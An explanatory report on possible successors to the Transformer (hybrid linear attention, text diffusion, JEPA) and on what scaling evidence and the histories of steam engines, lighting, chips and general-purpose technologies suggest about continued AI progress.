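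*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) states that Moonshot AI's hybrid was the first to beat full attention under fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the paper reports scores of 51.0 for the hybrid and 47.2 for full attention. The released model has 48 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. With texts of a million tokens, it generates each new token 6.3 times as fast as full attention.

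In July 2026 the company released a far larger hybrid. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model that has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use ordinary attention over compressed keys and values. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) calls it the leading open model at its release. It still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as i-SCOOP's *Kimi K3* (2026) notes, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses whether those models are hybrids.

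Moonshot AI says K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently overall as its predecessor, K2. The new attention layers account for only part of that gain, which also comes from sparser experts, new connections between layers, and better data and training methods.

### Text diffusion models

Diffusion models address a different problem, which is that writing a long answer one token at a time takes many consecutive passes through the network. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several in each pass, usually those where its predictions have the highest probability. To train it, developers hide a random share of the tokens in a text and have the model predict them from the rest. Developers report that open-weight diffusion models generate text about 2.5 times as fast as ordinary models of similar accuracy, and that commercial systems are up to 10 times as fast.

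Diffusion language models take more compute to train than ordinary autoregressive models, 16 times as much for the same loss according to an often-quoted estimate. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested that estimate in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* by training about 1,700 models with up to 2.1 billion parameters.

They found that part of the gap came from the measurement. Earlier studies scored diffusion models as if they filled in blanks in random order, which they don't do in practice. With the actual order, the estimate for the same trained models fell from 17.8 to 12.8 times. Most large diffusion models now also work through a text in blocks from left to right, which narrows the gap further:

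| Tokens the model fills in together | Compute needed, relative to an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Whole text | 12.8× |
| Blocks of 32 | 7.8× |
| Blocks of 8 | 4.6× |
| Blocks of 4 | 3.0× |

The block figures also rely on a more efficient network, with separate parts for reading the finished text and filling in the blanks. Smaller blocks make diffusion models more like ordinary language models, which reduces the compute needed for training but leaves fewer tokens to produce at once. The extra training compute could still be worthwhile for a heavily used model. Wang and colleagues also cite studies in which diffusion models eventually overtook ordinary ones when both were trained repeatedly on the same limited text, which would make diffusion more attractive if text runs short.

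The networks in these experiments are themselves Transformers. Diffusion changes what the network learns to predict and the order in which it generates text, so its success wouldn't make attention obsolete.

### Predicting representations and learning continually

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed another change of training goal in 2022, called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA model predicts an abstract representation of the missing part of its input, rather than the missing words or pixels themselves, so it can ignore unpredictable details. In a video of a car approaching a junction, it might learn to predict where the car will be without predicting every leaf on the trees behind it.

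Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of video. After training on another 62 hours of video, this time of robots, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in unfamiliar rooms. In *VL-JEPA* (2025), LeCun and colleagues compared JEPA with ordinary token prediction for describing images and videos, using the same visual encoder and data. Their model did better with half as many trainable parameters. These results are promising for vision, but they provide little evidence about whether JEPA could replace language models in programming or mathematics. V-JEPA 2 is itself built from Transformer layers.

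Continual-learning designs would let a model change permanently through experience. A standard model's parameters stay fixed after training, so anything it works out in one conversation disappears unless someone saves it as text. Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, interviews Zuzanna Stamirowska, whose company Pathway is working on models that learn from experience and reason without writing out each step. Pathway reported in 2025 that its design matched GPT-2's architecture at 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Those models are small and the baseline is old, so the result shows only that the design works as a language model.

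### Has any rival shown a larger scaling exponent?

A rival with a larger scaling exponent would matter most, because its advantage would grow with every increase in compute. The best recent comparisons give these exponents:

| Rival | Transformer's exponent | Rival's exponent |
|---|---|---|
| xLSTM | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 0.115 | 0.111 |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 0.115 | 0.101 |
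| Diffusion, whole text | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| Diffusion, blocks of 4 | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The numbers are comparable only within a row, because Beck's and Wang's teams fitted curves without a floor. The figures for Gated DeltaNet combine the separate exponents that Merrill and colleagues fitted for model size and data, as in the Chinchilla formula. They consider the differences between their designs not statistically significant.

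Only diffusion has a larger exponent than the Transformer it was compared with, and the difference is tiny. For whole-text diffusion, each tenfold increase in compute would shrink the 12.8-fold gap by about 14 percent, so closing it would take nearly 17 such increases. Wang and colleagues used one random seed and one learning rate throughout, so the difference in exponents may not be real.

The hybrid's clearest advantage is a constant factor. When Merrill and colleagues forced all designs to share the same exponents, the constant B, which sets how much loss comes from limited data, was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the Transformer. At any scale, the Transformer would need about 1.8 times as much text as the hybrid to reduce that part of the loss to the same level. Their very uncertain projections from the more flexible fit show savings that grow with model size. At 10²² operations, they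 expect the hybrid's loss to be 0.042 lower, with a 95 percent interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

The main evidence that architecture can change the scaling exponent is that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study that also found steeper scaling for Transformers in speech, but several other studies found that changing the architecture or training algorithm hardly affected the exponent. A successor to the Transformer could improve the exponent again, but that would be unusual.

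### Did the Transformer win because it suits the hardware?

Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Neural networks are her main example. The basic methods for training them existed decades before 2012 but became practical only when researchers ran them on graphics processors developed for video games.

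The Transformer fits this account well. Its large matrix multiplications suited graphics processors from the start, and chip designers and programmers have since spent years making those multiplications faster. A design that needs many small steps in sequence would be slow on the same chips even if it used fewer operations.

The recent rivals suggest that this advantage can be overcome. Linear attention became competitive once researchers found ways to write it as matrix multiplications, too. The 7-billion-parameter hybrid trained slightly faster than Olmo 3 in early tests, and Moonshot AI wrote its own software to run Kimi Delta Attention efficiently. It is also becoming possible to switch architectures without training a new model from scratch. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes converting a trained Transformer into a hybrid by choosing which attention layers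 to keep and then training the model further to recover its performance.

The simplest explanation for why rivals that run well on current chips haven't taken over is that their gains are too small to displace a design that engineers know well. A twofold gain in efficiency is valuable, but a failed training run is very expensive. The hardware lottery better explains why designs that can't use matrix multiplications are absent. Nobody has tested them at scale, so nobody knows how good they would be on chips built for them.

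### A better design could look worse at first

A successor with a larger exponent might lose every affordable test. Suppose a new design has an exponent of 0.105, compared with 0.093 for the Transformer, but needs three times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁸ operations. The formula for the compute-equivalent gain between two power laws then gives:

| Transformer's training compute | Compute the new design needs, relative to the Transformer |
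|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.0× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.8× |
| 10²² | 1.05× |
| 10²⁴ | 0.62× |
| 10²⁶ | 0.37× |

At 10²⁶ operations the new design would be nearly three times as efficient, but a researcher with a university budget could test it only at scales where it wastes compute. For example, *Attention Is Not What You Need* (Chong, 2025) tested an attention-free design with 13 to 18 million parameters, whose perplexity came within about 10 to 15 percent of a Transformer's. We can't tell from that result whether the design would always be slightly worse or would eventually overtake the Transformer at larger scale.

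Measuring the slope instead of a single point helps, but it takes precise data. The exponents in this example differ by 0.012. Merrill and colleagues had 35 measurements for each design and couldn't reliably distinguish exponents that differed by 0.014. One of the most careful studies available could therefore have missed a real improvement of this size.

Large companies can afford much better tests, but they have little reason to publish a successful one. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, the Transformer co-inventor, left Google to lead architecture research at OpenAI, according to 字母榜's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026). OpenAI evidently thinks architecture research can still yield gains, though it may be looking for refinements to the Transformer as well as a replacement.

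### LeCun, Sutskever and the case for scaling

LeCun argues that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, however much developers scale them. He says each token carries a small risk of taking an answer irreversibly off course, so errors accumulate in long answers. He also says that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a system needs an internal model of that world to plan its actions.

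The argument from errors now looks weaker. It assumes that models can't recover from mistakes, but reasoning models often do, and the tasks that models can complete keep getting longer. His argument about the physical world holds up better. Most of the striking results of 2026 came from mathematics and programming, where text contains nearly everything a model needs, so they don't show that a language model could learn a physical task such as repairing a boiler.

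Sutskever's view is more moderate. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, with a new age of research to follow. He thought that scaling models another hundredfold would make a difference but wouldn't transform what they can do. His main reason was that models do well on tests but generalise much worse than people. He later added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but something important would still be missing.

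The steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 partly supports Sutskever, because better methods probably contributed more to it than additional compute. But he was looking for a new principle of learning, and Magic's experience suggests that tens of modest improvements can produce a fall that large. The 2026 results don't settle whether something important is missing, because a model could solve very hard problems and still need far more examples than a person to learn a new job.

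Others who built the current methods have reached similar conclusions. Jerry Tworek strongly advocated reinforcement learning at OpenAI, but he now says it hasn't led to artificial general intelligence, and he is working on a new architecture, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). People with his experience know results that outsiders don't, but founders of new laboratories also have an obvious reason to call the old approach incomplete.

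The opposing view is that scale and steady refinement are enough. Pachocki holds a version of this view, predicting further important abilities at losses only slightly below today's. It has the better record so far, since the people who expected progress to stall without a new architecture were wrong about 2025 and 2026. But it is harder to refute, because its supporters can count almost any successful change as a refinement. For example, if the successors of hybrids such as Kimi K3 drop their remaining attention layers, the Transformer will have lost its central operation, but no single model will be clearly identifiable as the point where the architecture changed.

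## How long did earlier founding inventions keep improving?

Earlier inventions are a rough guide to whether refinement can continue for long without a new breakthrough. Steam engines, electric lamps and computer chips all improved for decades after the founding invention. Some designs stopped improving fairly early, but new designs usually kept the technology as a whole improving. People at the time rarely knew whether improvement was continuing or levelling off.

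### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen built his first successful steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed the steam, and air pressure pushed the piston into the resulting vacuum. Every stroke cooled the cylinder, so the engine burned a lot of coal to heat it again.

Mine owners judged engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise one foot with one bushel (84 pounds) of coal. A bushel of good coal releases heat equivalent to roughly 900 million foot-pounds, so dividing an engine's duty by 900 million gives its approximate efficiency. The duties below come from Nuvolari (2001), *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*.

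| Engine | Duty, in millions | Share of the coal's heat turned into work |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines before Smeaton | about 5 | 0.6% |
| Smeaton's Newcomen engine, 1772 | 9.45 | 1% |
| Watt's engine, early version | 18 | 2% |
| Watt's engine, mature version | 26 | 3% |
| Best Cornish engines, about 1821 | 47 | 5% |
| Best Cornish engines, by 1844 | over 100 | 11% |

John Smeaton nearly doubled the steam engine's duty (the work it did per unit of coal) without changing its operating principle. He built a small model engine, varied one part at a time and kept the best proportions. James Watt then added a separate condenser, patented in 1769. Steam condensed in this second vessel, which stayed cold, so the main cylinder could stay hot.

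Progress on the steam engine in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, then stalled for reasons that had little to do with engineering. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged mines a third of the money they saved on coal, and refused to license their patent to engineers who wanted to improve the engine. When the patent expired in 1800, the mine owners were content to save the fees and neglected their engines. In 1810, someone could easily have concluded that the steam engine was mature.

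In 1811, a group of mine managers began publishing *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly report on the design and performance of each steam engine. About a year later, Richard Trevithick built a pumping engine that used high-pressure steam, and left others free to copy it. By 1844, the best engines were nearly four times as efficient as Watt's. Engineers had raised the pressure further, cut off the steam earlier in the stroke so that it did more work by expanding, enlarged the boilers and reduced heat losses. William Pole, who wrote a treatise on these engines in 1844, found the changes so gradual that he could hardly say who had made them or when.

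Nuvolari attributes much of the improvement to the sharing of results. Investors often owned shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Engineers worked on one-off commissions, and a good published result helped them win the next one. They took out few patents, only 14 of the 873 that Britain granted for steam engines between 1750 and 1852. The explanation is convincing, but the reports and the high-pressure engine appeared at almost the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

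Watt's share of the gain is also hard to determine. His condenser at first improved on Smeaton's engine by a factor of 1.9. The total gain from the early engines to 1844 was about 20-fold, so the condenser accounts for only about a fifth of it on a logarithmic scale. But the Cornish engine was essentially a Watt engine running on high-pressure steam, and the later refinements might have achieved much less without the condenser. The Transformer's share of progress is hard to estimate for the same reason.

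Later engineers changed the design more radically. A compound engine lets steam expand in two or more cylinders in turn, which gets more work out of high pressures. Jonathan Hornblower built one in 1781, but Watt's patent kept him from developing it, and compound engines became common only in the second half of the nineteenth century. In 1884, Charles Parsons built a practical steam turbine, in which steam pushes against blades on a spinning shaft instead of a piston. Coal-fired power plants, which use turbines, typically turn about a third of the coal's heat into electricity, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). That is three times the efficiency of the best Cornish engines.

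### Artificial light

The economist William Nordhaus estimated how much light people have got from a given amount of energy, from open fires to modern lamps. Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* gives his figures in lumens, a measure of visible light, per watt:

| Source of light | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Open fire | 0.002 |
| Candle made from whale wax | 0.10 |
| Early gas lamp | 0.25 |
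| Filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 |

Nordhaus also calculated how long people had to work to pay for 1,000 lumen-hours, about as much light as a 60-watt filament bulb gives in 70 minutes. It took 5.4 hours in 1800, 13 minutes in 1900 and less than half a second in 1992. The working time fell 45,000-fold, while the efficiency of lamps rose only about 700-fold from the candle to the compact fluorescent. Higher wages and cheaper energy account for most of the rest.

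The cost of light kept falling even when lamps barely improved. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, a 60-hour work week paid for about five months of continuous light from a filament bulb in 1920 and ten years in 1990. An older text by Our World in Data attributes this fall to cheaper electricity, because the bulb itself had changed very little. Cheaper chips could likewise lower the cost of using a Transformer every year without any change to its design.

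The filament bulb made most of its progress early. Anderson and Saby (1979), in *The electric lamp*, trace its efficiency over a century. Edison's first successful lamp, with a filament of carbonised thread, gave 1.4 lumens per watt. By 1900 Edison believed that nobody could improve the carbon lamp further, and only one more significant improvement to carbon filaments followed. But the first tungsten filaments reached 7.8 lumens per watt soon afterwards and replaced all earlier kinds within about ten years. Irving Langmuir then doubled the efficiency by filling the bulb with an inert gas, which slowed the evaporation of the tungsten, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The History of the Light Bulb* (2013). In 1979 an ordinary 100-watt bulb gave about 17 lumens per watt, only slightly more than twice the efficiency of the first tungsten filaments.

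A filament can't do much better because it produces light by being hot, and about 80 percent of the energy leaves as radiation that people can't see. Fluorescent lamps, which went on sale in 1938, use an electric current to make mercury vapour give off ultraviolet light, which a coating on the glass turns into visible light. They reached 80 lumens per watt by 1979. Anderson and Saby noted that light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which produce light directly in a semiconductor, were neither cheap nor efficient enough at that time to light rooms. By 2013, LED replacement bulbs averaged 85 lumens per watt.

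New designs were worse at the start than these histories suggest. Edison's lamp was far less efficient than the arc lamps of the time, which gave up to 25 lumens per watt. It succeeded because arc lamps were noisy, flickered, gave off fumes and were much too bright for a home.

Gas lighting started modestly too. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* reports that gas lighting in Britain improved from 68 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour in 1800 to 880 in 1950, while candles improved from 28 in 1700 to 80 in 1900. It concludes that switching between sources mattered more than improving any one of them. But gas in 1800 was less efficient than candles in 1900, and most of the eventual gain from switching to gas came from later improvements to it, including the gas mantle, a mesh that glows brightly in the flame.

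### Computer chips

Chips have improved far more than engines or lamps. In the data Farmer and Lafond used, the cost of a transistor, the tiny switch used to build chips, fell by about 39 percent a year for 37 years. Over the whole period, it fell by a factor of roughly 100 million.

The number of transistors per chip grew almost as dramatically. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip for training AI models, has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres. That is a doubling about every two years, as Gordon Moore predicted in 1975. The number of transistors per square millimetre rose about 500,000-fold, doubling every 2.7 years. The rest of the increase came from larger chips.

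Engineers had to change the transistor several times to keep it improving. In a modern transistor, the voltage on a part called the gate controls whether current flows through a silicon channel. For decades, engineers could shrink all the parts together and lower the voltage to match, so smaller transistors used less power and switched faster. In the early 2000s this stopped working well, because very small transistors leaked current even when switched off.

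- In 2007, Intel introduced a new insulating material between gate and channel. The layer could be thicker, and leak less, without weakening the gate's control.
- From 2011, chipmakers turned the flat channel into an upright fin, so that the gate could control it from three sides.
- In 2022, Samsung began making transistors whose gate surrounds the channel completely.

Manufacturing methods also changed. Chipmakers print patterns onto silicon with light, and since 2019 they have used extreme ultraviolet light for the finest patterns because its much shorter wavelength allows smaller details.

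In all of these transistors, an electric field still controls a current, so the new versions would count as refinements under the structural test. But they needed new ideas and years of development, and the research effort behind each doubling grew enormously. The changes of structure are barely visible on a chart of transistor density, and a smooth curve of AI progress could hide equally large changes of method.

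Whether chips kept improving also depends on the measure. Processor clock speeds rose from under one megahertz in 1971 to nearly four gigahertz in 2004, but have not doubled since. By that measure, chips hit diminishing returns two decades ago. Designers instead used the extra transistors to do more work in parallel, which suits the matrix multiplications in a Transformer.

### One design or a whole technology?

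How long an invention kept improving depends a lot on how broadly we define it. The table uses the efficiency figures above.

| What counts as one invention | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Newcomen's engine, up to 1772 | about 2× |
| Watt's engine, including its Cornish versions | more than 5× |
| Piston pumping engines, up to 1844 | about 20× |
| Steam power, including turbines | about 60× |
| Filament lamps, 1879 to 1979 | about 12× |
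| Electric lamps, 1879 to 2013 | about 60× |
| Artificial light, from candles to LEDs | about 840× |

Edison's judgment was right for the carbon filament but would have been wrong for filament lamps in general, and even more so for electric light. People who disagree about the Transformer may likewise be defining the invention more or less broadly. If it is the dense Transformer of 2017, refinements have brought fairly little at equal compute. If it includes every network that uses attention, mixture of experts adds a large gain. If it is the language model, the gains from reinforcement learning also count.

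The narrow definition is more useful to someone deciding what to research, since an engineer who spent the 1930s perfecting filaments would have missed the fluorescent lamp. The broad definition is better for forecasting what users will get, because users don't care whether their light comes from a filament or a diode.

### Heat engines and the floor on loss

The reducible loss of a language model has a counterpart in steam power. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that even a perfect heat engine can turn only part of its heat into work. In modern terms, the highest possible efficiency is

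1 − T_cold / T_hot

where the two temperatures are those of the heat source and the surroundings, measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C, this is 1 − 303/373, or 19 percent. With steam at 600°C it is 65 percent. The remaining heat is lost however good the engine is, just as part of a language model's loss remains however good the model is. Improvements in total efficiency must shrink as an engine approaches its limit.

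Coal plants have limited room to become more efficient. Farmer and Lafond point out that even a spectacular improvement from one-third to two-thirds efficiency would only double the power from a tonne of coal. By contrast, solar panels halve in cost in about seven and a half years at their usual rate of improvement.

The comparison with language models fails in several ways. Anyone can now calculate Carnot's limit from two temperatures, but researchers can only estimate the loss floor. The engineers who built the early Cornish engines couldn't calculate their limit either, because Carnot hadn't published yet. Engineers can also raise their limit by using hotter steam, and better metals have let them do so many times. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to give it more of the preceding text, which can make the next word more predictable, but a better network can't make the text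 less random if the context stays the same.

The most important difference is how closely each measure tracks what users want. Mine owners wanted cheap pumping, and an engine at its physical limit could save no more coal. Models can get much better at completing the tasks AI users care about while their loss barely changes, so a model could be close to the lowest possible loss on human text and still be far from any limit on what it can do.

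Even physical limits can depend on definitions. A lamp that turned all its electricity into the green light our eyes see best would give 683 lumens per watt. White light has a lower limit, because it needs colours we see less well, and that limit depends on which mix of colours counts as acceptable white light. Anderson and Saby put it at 220 lumens per watt in 1979, while the U.S. Department of Energy's *2018 Solid-State Lighting* (2019) gives 325 for LEDs that produce all their colours directly and 255 as the practical limit for the usual kind, which uses a phosphor coating. Estimates of the lowest loss an AI model can reach are much less certain than these, so they are poor evidence that AI is about to stop improving.

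### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

People often describe the life of a technology as an S-curve, with slow improvement at first, then fast improvement, then a plateau. The usual formula is the logistic function:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here y is performance, L is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth and t₀ is the time when performance reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the formula is almost the same as L · e^(k(t − t₀)), which is ordinary exponential growth.

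The table compares an exponential that doubles every year with two S-curves that start out the same way but have different ceilings.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |

After six years, performance has risen about 60-fold and the three columns still differ by only about 6 percent, a gap that few measures of technology are precise enough to detect. After twelve years, the exponential is five times as high as the lower S-curve.

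A logistic curve's relative growth rate is k(1 − y/L), where y is the technology's current level and L is its ceiling, so the rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the technology has reached. At 10 percent of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 10 percent lower than at the start, and a forecaster would have to measure it to within a few percent to notice the change. By the time the growth rate has halved and the slowdown is obvious, the technology is halfway to its ceiling.

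Fitting an S-curve too early can also produce a false ceiling, because a few weak results in a row will look like the start of a plateau. The S-curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted to AI task lengths in February 2026 is probably a recent example.

### Do technologies really follow S-curves?

Technologies may not improve along an S-curve. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, Sood and Tellis (2005) examined 14 technologies from four markets. Performance mostly improved in steps, with long periods of no improvement followed by sharp jumps, rather than along the single S-curve that the business literature had led them to expect.

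Rival technologies in the data also sometimes crossed more than once or not at all, whereas in the textbook account a new technology starts below the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead. In later work, Sood and Tellis describe, for example, how gas-discharge lamps stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, then improved substantially after almost 20 years and retook the lead. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this irregular pattern into a forecasting model, Step And Wait, as an alternative to smooth rules such as Moore's law.

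This is good evidence against treating a flat stretch as the end of a technology. Cornish steam engines had such a stretch before 1811, and OpenAI's pretraining loss had one until 2026. Fourteen technologies are a small sample, though, and some steps come from how people measure progress. If a record includes only the best product on sale, it stays flat between launches even when the technology improves steadily in the laboratory. Industry-wide cost data tend to look smoother.

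### How far ahead do trends hold?

Farmer and Lafond tested how well simple extrapolation would have predicted the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For every possible starting date in the past, they calculated the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years, assumed it would continue, and compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

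Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year the cost moves by the average amount plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. Leaving out a constant factor, the average squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of past changes, grows as

τ + τ²/m

The term τ comes from the shocks that pile up after the forecast, and τ²/m from having estimated the trend from limited data. With five years of data, the formula gives 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead. The typical error is proportional to the square root of these values, so it is about nine times as large at 20 years as at one. More history shrinks the second term, but the first would remain even if the trend were known perfectly.

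The actual errors grew with time as the formula predicts. They were larger than a pure random walk would produce, so the researchers assumed that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. With this correction, their figures for transistors imply that a ten-year forecast from the end of the data would have been for a 150-fold fall in cost, with about a two-in-three chance of a fall between 50-fold and 470-fold. That range is wide, but it makes a standstill unlikely.

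Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias toward optimism when they extrapolated progress up to 11 years ahead. If most technologies had been approaching a ceiling, those forecasts would have been too optimistic on average. Progress was slightly slower than forecast beyond 11 years, but they had much less data that far ahead. Straight-line extrapolation is therefore a reasonable default for about a decade, as long as the forecast comes with wide margins of error.

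Knowing how much an industry has produced adds little to a forecast of its costs. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this rule with extrapolating cost over time and found that the two usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. When production grows exponentially, as it often does, both methods predict a similar fall in cost. AI researchers likewise have trouble separating progress over time from progress with compute.

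These results are about cost, and AI capability has no comparable unit. They also cover technologies whose inputs could mostly keep growing, so the past trend would be a poor guide if spending on AI stopped growing.

### Technologies that stalled early

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no statistically significant fall. That made sense for a study of improving technologies, but they relied on each technology's full history, so a forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to leave out. The error margins therefore apply to technologies that turned out to improve, and are too narrow for a new technology that might not.

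Nuclear power is the most striking of the 13. The first commercial plant opened in 1956, around when solar cells were first put to practical use. Solar modules then became about 2,330 times cheaper by 2013, while nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive. For several decades, expert forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. Part of the cost increase paid for greater safety, so the increase doesn't mean that engineers learned nothing.

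Many other failures never enter such a dataset, because nobody keeps long records of a product that few people buy. In 1895, D. McFarlane Moore introduced electric lamps made of glass tubes up to 60 metres long. They had good colour and were popular for a while, but they were falling out of use by 1912, and histories of lighting cover tungsten lamps in more detail.

Steam engines, electric lamps and chips are famous because they kept improving, so we can't use them to estimate how often promising inventions keep improving. The Transformer's first nine years already distinguish it from inventions that failed immediately, but nuclear power also seemed promising nine years after its first commercial plant.

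## Why do general-purpose technologies pay off late, and does AI fit the pattern?

Steam engines, electric motors and computers all improved for decades before they added much to economic growth. Economists call them general-purpose technologies, and usually explain the delay by saying that users must first reorganise their work around them. AI fits the pattern so far. The models have improved very fast, but most firms use them little, and economists can find only a small effect on national productivity.

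### Why improvements and uses depend on each other

In *General purpose technologies "Engines of growth"?* (1995), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg describe a general-purpose technology as one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that leads its users to make inventions of their own. They argue that improvements to the technology make those inventions more profitable, and that more inventions in turn make it more profitable to improve the technology.

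Suppose an AI company could make its model more accurate for $100 million. Its only customers, translation agencies, would pay just $60 million more for the better model, so the company doesn't improve it. Meanwhile, a software firm could spend $20 million on a tool that checks contracts. The tool would earn the firm $15 million with today's model, or $40 million with the better one, after paying the AI company $50 million in fees. Neither project is profitable on its own, but if both go ahead, the AI company makes a profit of $10 million and the software firm makes $20 million. Once the better model exists, a third firm may be able to build a product for hospitals, and its fees would help pay for the next improvement.

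The process can start slowly because companies wait for one another. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that firms acting separately tend to innovate too little and too late. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, from *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall while firms are still developing the products and skills that go with a new general-purpose technology. Growth picks up when enough of these exist.

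### Electric motors

The best-known case is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). According to a History News Network summary, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts, and builders stacked the floors around it. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* explains that owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. The large gains came later, when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, build on a single floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates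 this shift to 1880 to 1930. He found that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same labour and capital.

David argued that adoption was slow because most owners had steam plants that still worked, so replacing them didn't pay. Electric motors reached 50 percent adoption only in the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the sharp rise in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to the new kind of factory. New management methods and the economic conditions of the 1920s also contributed.

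### Steam power

Steam took even longer to pay off. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added each year to growth in British labour productivity, or output per worker. He counted the gains from workers having more steam power to use and from that power becoming cheaper to supply.

| Period | Yearly fall in the real cost of steam power | Added by stationary engines, in percentage points | Added by engines and railways together |
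|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0% (assumed) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 1.2% | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 3.5% | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 1.7% | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Steam's largest contribution came about 80 years after Watt patented his engine. The early figures are tiny because there was so little steam power. Between 1760 and 1800, steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3 percent a year, but income from steam engines was only 0.1 percent of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.004 percentage points a year. Between 1870 and 1910, horsepower per worker grew slightly more slowly, but the engines' share of income had risen to 2.2 percent, so the contribution was 0.09 percentage points a year.

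The delay also had a different cause from the one David described, because it depended more on improving the engine than on redesigning the factory. Water power stayed cheap, and high-pressure engines weren't worth buying for a textile mill until a better boiler arrived in the early 1840s.

By this standard, computers raised productivity quickly. Crafts points out that information technology was already adding 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. Yet Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts's figures leave out steam's indirect benefits, such as industries moving closer together, which may have been substantial after 1850. Including them would make steam's contribution look larger but even later.

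### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that part of the delay is a measurement error. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit a year. When it adopts AI, 20 of them spend a year redesigning processes and training colleagues. Measured productivity falls by 20 percent, to 80 units from 100 employees, because nobody records the new processes as output. If the firm then makes 120 units a year with the same employees, measured productivity rises by 50 percent, although it is only 20 percent higher than before the firm adopted AI. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

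For the whole economy, the error in yearly productivity growth is

true growth − measured growth = m · s · (g_I − g_K)

Here m is the unrecorded investment that goes with each dollar of recorded investment in the new technology, s is the recorded investment as a share of output, and g_I and g_K are the growth rates of that investment and of the capital stock. If m is 3, s is 1 percent, investment grows by 40 percent a year and the capital stock by 10 percent, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.9 percentage points. If investment growth later drops to 5 percent, the figures overstate it by 0.15 points.

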